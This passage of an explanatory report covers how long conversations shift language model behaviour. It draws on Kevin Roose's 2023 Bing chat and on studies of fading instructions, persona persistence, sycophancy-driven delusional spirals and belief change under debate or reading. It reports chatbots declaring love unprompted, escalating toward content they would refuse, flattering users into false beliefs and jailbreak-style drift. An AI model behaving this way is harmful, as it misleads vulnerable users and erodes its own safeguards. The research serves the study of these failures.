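# How users and accumulated context change a language model's behaviour over long conversations

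## How a conversation changes what a model says next

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained to predict text. A model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the same question can get one answer at the start of a chat and a different one two hours later. When a model's behaviour gradually moves away from how it behaved at the start of a conversation, researchers call the change *drift*. Much drift is harmless, and some of it is what the user wants, as when a model tutoring a struggling student simplifies its explanations. In other conversations, the model ends up encouraging a delusion or writing something it would have refused to write in its first reply.

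### Bing in February 2023

The problem first got wide public attention in February 2023, when Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a chatbot built into its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI. On February 14 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours. Roose (2023) published the full transcript along with his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*.

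The transcript contains 61 messages from Roose. The chatbot answered the early ones politely, declining to show its operating rules and writing that it had no wish to change them. In the 15th message Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people repress, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that it was just a chat mode and might not have one. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible, and it wrote a monologue about being tired of rules and wanting to be alive. Roose then asked what destructive acts the shadow self would enjoy, and later asked for something darker. A safety filter replaced the most extreme replies with a stock message. In its reply to the 44th message the chatbot wrote that it was in love with Roose, and it returned to this when he asked about films and programming languages. When he asked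 for help buying a rake, it gave a normal answer, but two replies later it was writing about its love for him again.

The next day, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft said that very long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. On February 17 Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a *turn* is one user message and the reply. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and that the context had to be cleared after each session to avoid confusing the model. The following week it raised the session limit to six turns, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing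 Bing Chat Back* reported. By April, Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift" and still limiting turns to address it, according to *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures.

A cap of five would have ended Roose's chat at the request to see the rules, ten messages before the shadow self came up. The cap is therefore a sensible precaution, but it is little help in finding the cause of the chatbot's behaviour, because a short session removes the user's pushing, the chatbot's strange replies and the length of the text all at once. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love.

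### What the model receives at each turn

A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it turns input into output, stay the same throughout a chat. The model that declared its love at turn 44 had the same weights as when it politely refused at turn 5, but it was responding to different text. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, explains how the text builds up. On each turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and its reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. All the text the model receives when it writes a reply is its *context*. Besides the conversation, this usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and any documents or search results. Bing's model, for example, received the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and the top search results.

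Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use a notation that makes this easier to talk about. Write $p(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to a new message $x$ when the rest of its context is $c$. The software draws a reply from this distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so two runs from an identical context can come out differently. Turn $t$ of a simple chat then looks like this:

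$$y_t \sim p(y \mid x_t, c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, x_t, y_t)$$

The function $p$ is the same at every turn and only $c$ grows. Because $y_t$ appears in both expressions, a reply that came out odd by chance at turn 10 is part of the input from turn 11 onward, for as long as it stays in the context.

The notation also gives a way to measure drift. Geng and colleagues compare $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ with $p(y \mid x, c)$, which is like asking the same question in a fresh chat and after context has accumulated. They distinguish *intentional* context, in which another party tries to change the model's position, from *non-intentional* context, in which the model only reads or does research. Either kind can shift the model's answers.

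A model's context has a maximum size. On several current Claude models it is a million tokens, but a long enough chat will fill any window. A chat interface may then drop the oldest text first, which removes the ordinary opening of the conversation and keeps the later, drifted part. Other systems use *compaction*, in which a model summarises the older turns and the summary replaces them. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, worries that odd behaviour could end up in the summary, especially about how the user likes to be treated. *Context rot* also occurs well before the window is full. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Isabella He, 2026) describes it as a decline in the model's ability to recall what is in its context as the context gets longer. This loss of accuracy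 can contribute to drift, for example when an early instruction stops having much effect, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would move in one particular direction.

Memory features carry text from one chat into another. Claude Code, a programming tool, keeps notes that the model wrote in previous sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, into each new conversation. In 2023, Microsoft cleared the chat to stop earlier text from affecting the model's replies, but with memory switched on, a new chat no longer starts with an empty context ($c = \varnothing$).

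### Why a model's own replies count as evidence

Anthropic explains that in the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents such as stories and conversations continue. To predict dialogue well, it has to infer from the text so far what sort of person is speaking. A character who has been jealous for ten pages will probably be jealous on the eleventh. A chat transcript is also a document, and the model wrote much of it, so its earlier replies are evidence about what kind of speaker should give the next one.

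In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person using a chatbot is interacting with something roughly like a character in a generated story. The character a model presents is called its *persona*, and by default it is a helpful assistant. An experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests how quickly a model can adjust to another character. Given text written in some role, a model with no instruction about the role assigned very low probability to the opening words. Over the next several dozen tokens, the probabilities it assigned rose towards those of a model prompted with the role from the start. The paper speculates that the model shifts probability from the Assistant to the new character as evidence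 accumulates, though simple adjustment to a style of writing would produce a similar curve.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran a cleaner test of whether a model's own words matter. A model gets a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport. The experimenter fills in the model's answer as Yes in one copy of the conversation and No in the other, and then asks a different question about chess. The two copies differ by a single token. Armstrong measured the effect as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

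$$\kappa = L_{\text{Yes}} - L_{\text{No}}$$

Here $L_{\text{Yes}}$ is the log-odds of Yes on the second question when the planted first answer was Yes, and $L_{\text{No}}$ is the log-odds of Yes when it was No. If earlier answers had no influence, $\kappa$ would be zero. Across 3,600 question pairs and 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the first answer shifted the second, sometimes towards the same word and sometimes away from it, depending on the two questions and the model. The conversation included no request for consistency, and the user had expressed no view for the model to agree with. The effect is therefore distinct from *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. These exchanges, with two questions and one-word answers, were much shorter and simpler than the two-hour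 conversation with Bing.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 150 real conversations and found that the model wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply in 14.3% of turns, and at least once in 39.3% of conversations. In one case, a user asked for code using one data-analysis method and then asked to switch to another, but the new code kept a setting that belonged to the first method. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged replies. None was flagged again, which rules out length alone as the cause. This result is less surprising than it may seem, because replacing the earlier replies also removed the material the model could have carried over from them.

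Mistakes in the context can also lead a model to make new, different mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models err more often when their context contains more of their own past errors, beyond the effect of context length, and that this happens in larger models too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that performance dropped by 10–20% across 11 models when the context contained failed attempts.

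Most of a model's earlier replies make little difference to its final answer, but a few make a large difference. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 completed conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of those conversations had at least one reply whose replacement raised the score.

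### Escalation and jailbreaks

The experiments above concern answers and errors, but the worry about safety is that the same process can lead a model to produce content it would normally refuse. *Escalation* is drift in which each step goes somewhat further than the last towards harmful or extreme content. The shadow-self part of Roose's chat is a fair example, since both the requests and the replies got darker. A *jailbreak* means getting a model to produce what its safety training should prevent, and the word usually implies intent. This report uses *jailbreak-style drift* for a conversation that reaches the same result, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats.

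Sycophancy can drive escalation, but each can occur without the other. A model can flatter a user in its first reply, before any drift has occurred. Drift can also go against the user's wishes, as when the chatbot flatly contradicted Roose's statement that he was happily married.

### Three sources of change

A *user-directed shift* is a change in a model's behaviour that follows what the user asked for, argued for or introduced. For example, a user shows a chatbot a short story and gets mild praise with two suggestions. The user replies that praise is useless and asks for the review a hostile critic would write. The chatbot's next two replies are far harsher than its first because the user asked for that change.

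In a *model-originated shift*, the model introduces the change before the user asks for or suggests it. For example, a user is planning a week of dinners with a chatbot. In its third reply, the chatbot adds that supermarkets are hiding what they put in their food. The user ignores this and asks how long lentils take to cook. The chatbot gives a time and then returns to the supermarkets at greater length.

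A *feedback loop* is a shift in which user and model each build on the other's last step. For example, a user mentions seeing the same number on two receipts, and the chatbot calls it a striking coincidence. The user then looks for the number and finds it four more times. The chatbot suggests there may be a pattern, the user asks what the pattern means, and the chatbot offers a meaning. Neither of them proposed at the start that the number was a message, and no step was very large. A long exchange like this, in which the two reinforce beliefs that no longer match reality, is a *delusional spiral*.

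In Roose's transcript, both Roose and the chatbot shaped what the chatbot said. Roose introduced the shadow self and, in the third message, the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, which the chatbot later "confessed" to as a secret. The talk of love seems to have come more from the chatbot, which kept returning to it despite repeated requests to change the subject. Earlier messages from both sides had led up to it, although Roose wrote that it came out of nowhere. The chatbot had written about becoming Roose's "friend and partner and ally" before the shadow self came up, and Roose later appealed to it "as a friend" and asked whether they could be friends. The chatbot asked whether Roose liked it, Roose said yes, and it declared its love two replies later. Its question was one of a set of three, about belief, trust and liking, which then closed 15 of its last 18 replies.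 This repetition is what one would expect from a model continuing the pattern of its own text, though that doesn't explain where the pattern came from. Determining how much each side contributed would require rerunning the conversation with one side's messages changed, which nobody can do with the Bing of February 2023.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can predict how a model should behave if, for instance, the model treats its context as evidence about which character it is playing. These predictions help researchers decide what to test. But a theory can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what happens inside the model.

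Experiments are better for establishing causes, since the researcher can change one thing and hold the rest constant, as Armstrong did with a single token. To get longer conversations, researchers often use a *simulated user*, a second model that plays the human. It can run thousands of times at little cost, but it may not behave much like a person in distress. A *replay test* is closer to real life because it gives a model a recorded conversation up to some point and examines how the model continues it. When researchers alter the earlier replies but keep the recorded user messages, as Li and colleagues did, the test misses how the user would have reacted to the altered replies, which is half of any feedback loop. Many of these studies also rely on an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores the messages, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the results.

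Researchers can look for changes inside a model by measuring its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that activations moved away from the default persona during a chat with a simulated user in emotional distress. Such measurements can detect changes that are hard to see in the wording, but they require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

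Transcripts of real conversations are the only direct record of what happens between chatbots and their users, but they are a skewed sample. The famous ones became public because something went wrong, and Roose's chat was among roughly the longest 1%, by Microsoft's figures.

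## Theories of why context shifts behaviour

Four explanations of drift are specific enough to yield predictions about long conversations. The opening instructions may lose influence as more text follows them. Drift may rise to a certain level and stay there. Each message may act as evidence about how the model should behave, and this evidence may accumulate until the model's behaviour switches. Or the model may tend to repeat whatever it did in its last few replies. If fading instructions cause the drift, repeating them should mostly fix it, whereas a model that responds to accumulated evidence can look stable for many turns and then change within a few.

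### Fading attention to the opening instructions

Language models process text with a mechanism called attention, which runs many times in parallel in units called heads. For each new token, each head assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. The system prompt has a fixed length, so as a conversation grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text that shares this total. If a head spread its weight evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $i$ tokens of conversation would get a share of $P/(P+i)$. A 500-token prompt would get half the weight after 500 tokens of conversation, 10% after 4,500 and 1% after 49,500.

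*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, talk to each other for eight turns. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. The researchers then went back through the conversation, replaced the user's message at each turn with a fixed test question, and scored the new answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how much of a reply is in French. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations, using random pairs from a set of 100 prompts. Over the eight turns, the model followed its own prompt less closely and its partner's prompt more closely, even though it could only pick up the partner's prompt from the partner's messages.

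To look for a cause of drift, Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. As they acknowledge, this shows only that attention decay and drift occur together. The evidence also comes from a single head, in a different model from the one whose drift they had measured. Boosting attention to the system prompt balanced following the prompt with general performance better than two other methods did, which is some evidence that attention plays a causal role.

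Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran a more controlled test. Xiang gave models of up to 1.5 billion parameters two different prompts, followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the models' activations were at each later point. Because the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens the difference $\delta$ had shrunk roughly as a power of $t$:

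$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

In trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. With $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. The difference faded about as fast between two unrelated sentences as between two that differed by one word. In a model of 160 million parameters, Xiang stopped the fading, at least at early stages of training, by adding enough attention to the prompt to cancel its shrinking share.

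Xiang also proved that for a broad class of models with $L$ layers, the difference eventually falls at least as fast as $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$, up to a constant. For trained models, the constant is so large that the bound is of no use for conversations of realistic length. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) instead models the effect of a prompt's framing over the first 100 tokens of a poem as an exponential decay towards a floor, so some of the influence never fades. Over so few tokens, the two kinds of curve can look very similar.

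In an ordinary chat, the system prompt also shapes the model's replies, which remain in the context. A model told to write in French can continue from its own earlier French replies, even if it now attends much less to the instruction itself. If fading attention is the cause, instruction-following should therefore decline quickly at first and then more slowly, and instructions that show up in every reply should last longest.

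Fading attention doesn't predict how a model's behaviour will change. A model that stops following its prompt has to get its behaviour from somewhere else, and in the experiment with two chatbots it got some of it from its partner. A second limitation, more important for safety, is that fading attention is a good explanation for a chatbot that forgets to answer in French but, on its own, a poor one for escalation. Models refuse harmful requests mainly because of their training, which is stored in the weights, and a long conversation doesn't change the weights.

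### Drift that levels off

It is natural to assume that drift keeps growing as a conversation goes on. In October 2025, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argued that it settles at an equilibrium instead. They measure drift at turn $t$ by comparing the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the user's original goal. If $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a continuation $y$, the measure is

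$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers then describe how it changes from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift, $\eta_t$ is limited random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder. The important assumption is that $g_t$ is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high. Under this assumption, $g_t$ acts as a restoring force that keeps divergence near a level $D^*$, where the expected change is zero. Reminders lower that level.

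Dongre and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while each new message encouraged it to break those rules, for instance by asking for a personal anecdote. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep rising. In the customer task, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6–12% across three open-weight models. An LLM judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose more clearly, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

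The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than the evidence that divergence stays bounded. To look for the force, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change at each turn:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \hat{D}^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

The researchers take a negative slope $b$ as the sign of a pull back towards equilibrium, but random noise would also produce one. If $D_t$ varied randomly around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, a high value would usually precede a lower one, and the slope would be about −1. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B, with and without reminders, lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders is −2.44, and an equation with that slope describes swings that get wider every turn instead of settling. The rewriting task ran for eight turns, which gives only seven changes per conversation.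 The theory also requires reminders to lower the equilibrium, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 when the researchers added them.

Another problem is that $D_t$, which the researchers call a proxy for drift, measures it imperfectly. A model that writes differently from GPT-4.1 will have a high $D_t$ from the first turn, even if it hasn't drifted. And because GPT-4.1 is given the same conversation, $D_t$ can stay flat while the conversation shifts both models in the same direction.

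A newer experiment with a more direct measure found no levelling off. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judges scored how strongly the student's messages showed symptoms, from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 14 turns and was still falling at the end. Restating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22–27%.

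Leins and colleagues don't see this as a contradiction. The customer's goal keeps coming up in a customer-service conversation, which may repeatedly remind the model of it, whereas the friend in their experiment never restated the student's persona. The decline was also steepest at the beginning, so the scores may well have levelled off later with little of the persona left, and a stable score is reassuring only if it is acceptably high.

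### Messages as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) addresses why a model might behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly, which neither fading attention nor an equilibrium explains. Its explanation is based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A model has learned many ways of behaving in training, and the context is evidence about which one applies now.

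The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If $P_n$ is the chance that the model behaves in some new way after $n$ messages, then

$$\ln\frac{P_n}{1-P_n} = \ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

The starting chance $P_0$ reflects the model's training. Each $e_i$ measures how much better message $i$ fits the new behaviour than the old one, and it is negative if the message fits the old one better. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of behaving in the new way at the start and that every message adds 0.5:

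| Messages | Log-odds | Chance of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 5 | −2.1 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 15 | 2.9 | 95% |

Each message carries the same weight as evidence, but the first five raise the chance of a reply showing the new behaviour by 10 percentage points, and the next five raise it by 49. Someone who sees one reply per message has about a three in four chance of finding the first five replies all normal, and the steady pressure then looks like a sudden change. If one of those early replies does show the new behaviour, it joins the context and becomes evidence too.

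A low starting chance gives limited protection. If the model in this example began at 0.01% instead of 1%, the log-odds would start at −9.2, and it would take 19 messages rather than 10 to pass even odds. Training that made the behaviour a hundred times rarer would therefore only roughly double the number of messages needed.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They filled the context with up to 128 questions about whether the assistant would say a certain thing, each with the answer that fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same spirit. It followed the predicted S-shaped curve. They also pushed the model towards or away from the persona by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, a technique called steering, which moved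 the whole curve to the left or right. One equation described both effects:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

In this equation, $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to the data. Setting the left side to zero gives the tipping point, the number of examples at which the new behaviour becomes the more likely one. The predicted tipping points correlated with the real ones at 0.97 for steering strengths left out of the fitting.

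Because the exponent $1-\alpha$ is less than 1, later examples add less than earlier ones. A constant 0.5 per message is therefore a simplification, and it can change the result a lot. If the first message added 0.5 and the total grew with the square root of the number of messages, the model in the example would need about 85 messages to reach even odds.

Real conversations are also messier than these tests. The researchers wrote every answer in the context themselves, and every example pointed the same way. In a chat, some messages point back towards ordinary behaviour, and nobody knows in advance how much each message will affect the model. Still, unlike the other accounts, the theory implies that users could cause jailbreak-style drift by accident. The same S-shaped curve describes deliberate jailbreaks that work by filling the context with examples, and the equation has no term for the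 user's intentions. A person who unintentionally supplies the same evidence over an evening of increasingly strange conversation should therefore get the same result.

### Persistence of past behaviour

The evidence account gives no special status to the model's own replies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, first released in February 2026) focuses on them, and examines whether a model that has just refused a request, flattered a user or hallucinated (stated something false as fact) is more likely to do the same in its next reply.

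Their framework, called History Echoes, looks for this persistence both in the model's replies and in its activations. For the replies, they treat a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. There are two states, one in which the reply shows the behaviour (+) and one in which it doesn't (−). Their measure of persistence is the trace of the matrix of transition probabilities, which is the sum of the chances of staying in each state:

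$$\mathrm{Tr} = P(+\mid+) + P(-\mid-)$$

If the previous reply made no difference, the sum would be 1. Any amount above 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is when the previous reply showed it than when it didn't. The researchers tested three open-weight models on conversations built from standard test questions, with similar questions placed next to each other to keep to a topic. The sum averaged 1.31, ranging from about 1.12 for hallucination to about 1.58 for refusal. On one of the two refusal datasets, a model refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after answering.

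Much of this persistence has a simpler explanation. When similar questions are grouped together, a harmful question usually follows another harmful one, so even a model with no memory would produce runs of refusals. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the persistence mostly disappeared. They take this to mean that persistence depends on a coherent topic, but the simpler explanation predicts the same result. A better test kept the question the same and varied only what came before it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sums in this test were 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, and 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy. Persistence therefore looks real, but much smaller for refusal than the main results suggest, while it held up better for sycophancy.

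The study's second measure is the angle between two averages of the model's activations at the start of each answer, one for answers with the behaviour and one for answers without it. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and only 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across models and datasets, wider angles went with stronger persistence, with a correlation of 0.78. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations rotated only 77% of the way on average. The researchers call this a "geometric trap". The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the points form three clusters, one for each behaviour, and it largely reflects refusal scoring high on both measures and hallucination scoring low.

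Persistence of this kind is short-lived. In a two-state chain with a sum of 1.57, one refusal raises the chance of refusing by 57 percentage points in the next reply, 32 in the one after and about 6 by the fifth. Simhi and colleagues found some direct influence from two and three replies back, so the real decline is slower. The Bing chatbot's return to its declarations of love, two replies after a normal answer about rakes, also suggests that replies before the last one have an influence. Repeating the last reply's behaviour produces runs of the same behaviour, so escalation needs something else to make the behaviour more extreme. Persistence could then keep the model from returning to its earlier behaviour.

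### Models of the user

All four accounts treat the user's messages as given, but in a feedback loop the user changes too. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models the user's side of the conversation. Its simulated user is an ideal reasoner who always updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident in it. In the simulation, the claim is true.

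Every turn has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts at random. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$ the chatbot is sycophantic and picks whatever claim best supports the opinion that the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
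4. The user updates, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 turns for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It became significantly more common even at $\pi = 0.1$, and when the chatbot was always sycophantic it happened in half of the conversations. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled users less often. Sycophancy creates feedback, because a user who leans towards the falsehood voices it more often and so gets more support for it.

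The user's belief follows the same arithmetic as the evidence account. Each claim moves the user's log-odds by about 0.4, so a user who starts undecided reaches 99% certainty once the claims for one side outnumber those for the other by 12.

Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the falsehood, so a chatbot that never lies can still confirm a false belief in most turns. Warning the user also helps. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how much. Spiralling became much rarer, but for values of $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5 it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values it declined again, because extreme sycophancy is easy to notice. With this wary user, a truthful chatbot that selected its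 facts did more harm than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

In this model the chatbot's sycophancy stays at $\pi$ from the first turn to the last, and only the user changes. The transcript would still look like escalation, with the user's claims getting more confident and the chatbot agreeing throughout. A chatbot that seems to drift in a transcript might therefore have said the same things on the first turn to a user who was already convinced.

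In later models, the chatbot can change too. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy adapts to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial view once it passes a critical threshold. These models show that spirals can arise from simple assumptions, but not how often they occur in real life.

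*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) models both sides of chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions. In the model, each delusional message raises the log-odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect then fades. The user's messages had a strong effect on the chatbot's, but it halved in less than one reply. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but that effect took two and a half replies to halve and was the largest influence when averaged over the conversations. This supports the persistence account, but if a conversation stays on one delusional topic for an hour, the chatbot's messages will resemble each other whether or not the earlier ones caused the later ones.

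### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions about the course of a conversation and about what happens when a researcher interferes with it.

| Account | Course over turns | Neutral text of the same length replaces the earlier chat | Someone restates the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Loss of instruction-following, fast and then slower | The loss remains | Recovery, until more text follows |
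| Equilibrium | Rise to a level, then fluctuation around it | No clear prediction | A lower level while reminders continue |
| Evidence | Little change, then a rapid switch and a plateau | The shift disappears | One more piece of evidence, perhaps too little after the switch |
| Persistence | Runs of the same behaviour | The shift disappears | Little effect unless the next reply changes |

Researchers have already tried restating the instructions. Reminders partly worked in the ADHD experiment, but the result is hard to interpret because it fits the fading-attention, equilibrium and evidence accounts about equally well.

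A smooth average curve doesn't show whether behaviour changes gradually within each conversation. If 200 conversations each switch abruptly, but at different points, their average still changes gradually. The smooth decline that Li and colleagues found in 2024 could therefore consist of many sudden changes. To find out, researchers would have to stop a single conversation at every turn and sample many replies from the same context.

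A sharper test would be to send the same user messages in an ordinary conversation and a drifted one of equal length. If there is an equilibrium, behaviour in both should end up at the same level. If behaviour merely persists, the gap between them should shrink by a similar fraction every turn. In the simplest version of the evidence account, the gap in log-odds should stay constant, because the same messages add the same amount to both. *The Assistant Axis* reports that the latest user message predicts a model's internal state well, which suggests the gap would close fairly quickly.

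Researchers could also put the same odd claim in a user's message or in the model's reply and compare the effects. If the effects are equal, they come from the claim's value as evidence. If the claim has more effect in the reply, the model's own past behaviour has an additional influence. This comparison would help separate shifts that users direct from shifts that originate with the model.

More than one account may be right. Suppose that messages act as evidence but that a fraction $f$ of the accumulated evidence fades every turn, as attention decay might cause. If $S_t$ is the accumulated evidence and each turn adds $e$, then

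$$S_{t+1} = (1-f)\,S_t + e$$

and $S$ levels off at $e/f$. This is an equilibrium, but one that comes from evidence and forgetting. Take the model that starts with a 1% chance of the new behaviour and gains 0.5 per turn. If a tenth of the evidence fades each turn, the chance levels off at 60%. If a fifth fades, it never gets above 11%.

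## Experiments with scripted and simulated conversations

Researchers can most directly test whether a conversation has changed a model's views by asking for them before and after. They can vary what happens in between, for instance by having the model debate an opponent, read a political book or respond to a user who won't accept its answer. Most of these experiments replace the human with a script or a simulated user, so the results depend partly on how the stand-in behaves.

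### Asking, exposing and asking again

In November 2025, Geng and colleagues ran a broad test in which a model answered a question, did something that added text to its context, and then answered the question again.

In two of the four activities, another model tried to change the tested model's position. For the debates, the researchers paired models from different developers and told each that the other held the opposing view, without restricting how they argued. In the persuasion task, one model had ten rounds to persuade the other using a single technique, such as citing facts, appealing to values or telling stories that invite empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists perform when they had a permit to gather but none for their loudspeakers and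 projections.

In the other two activities, nobody argued with the model. It either read up to 80,000 words of a political work or researched the work on the web, then answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. Seven of the 14 works were conservative, including Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven were progressive, including Marx's *Capital*.

Geng and colleagues measured *stated belief* by asking the model to choose between two opposing statements and to give a degree of agreement from 0 to 100. They measured *behaviour* by giving the model a task, such as deciding as a city official what to do about the street artists, or using software tools to approve or deny travellers at a border checkpoint. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which side the action favoured. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed sides, with stated belief before the slash and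 behaviour after it. The persuasion column covers arguments based on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
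| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 was the easiest to argue out of a position and Grok 4 the most affected by reading. Research had less effect on stated views than reading did, probably because the research agents collected short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text reached the context. (Geng's own summary, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), describes Grok 4 as having been trained on the 80,000 words. In the experiment it only read them.)

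A shift in this table can be towards more caution, and some of GPT-5's large shift probably was. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the borderline requests, and Geng and colleagues think these refusals helped it convince its opponent that a request might be dangerous.

### Why actions changed later than stated views

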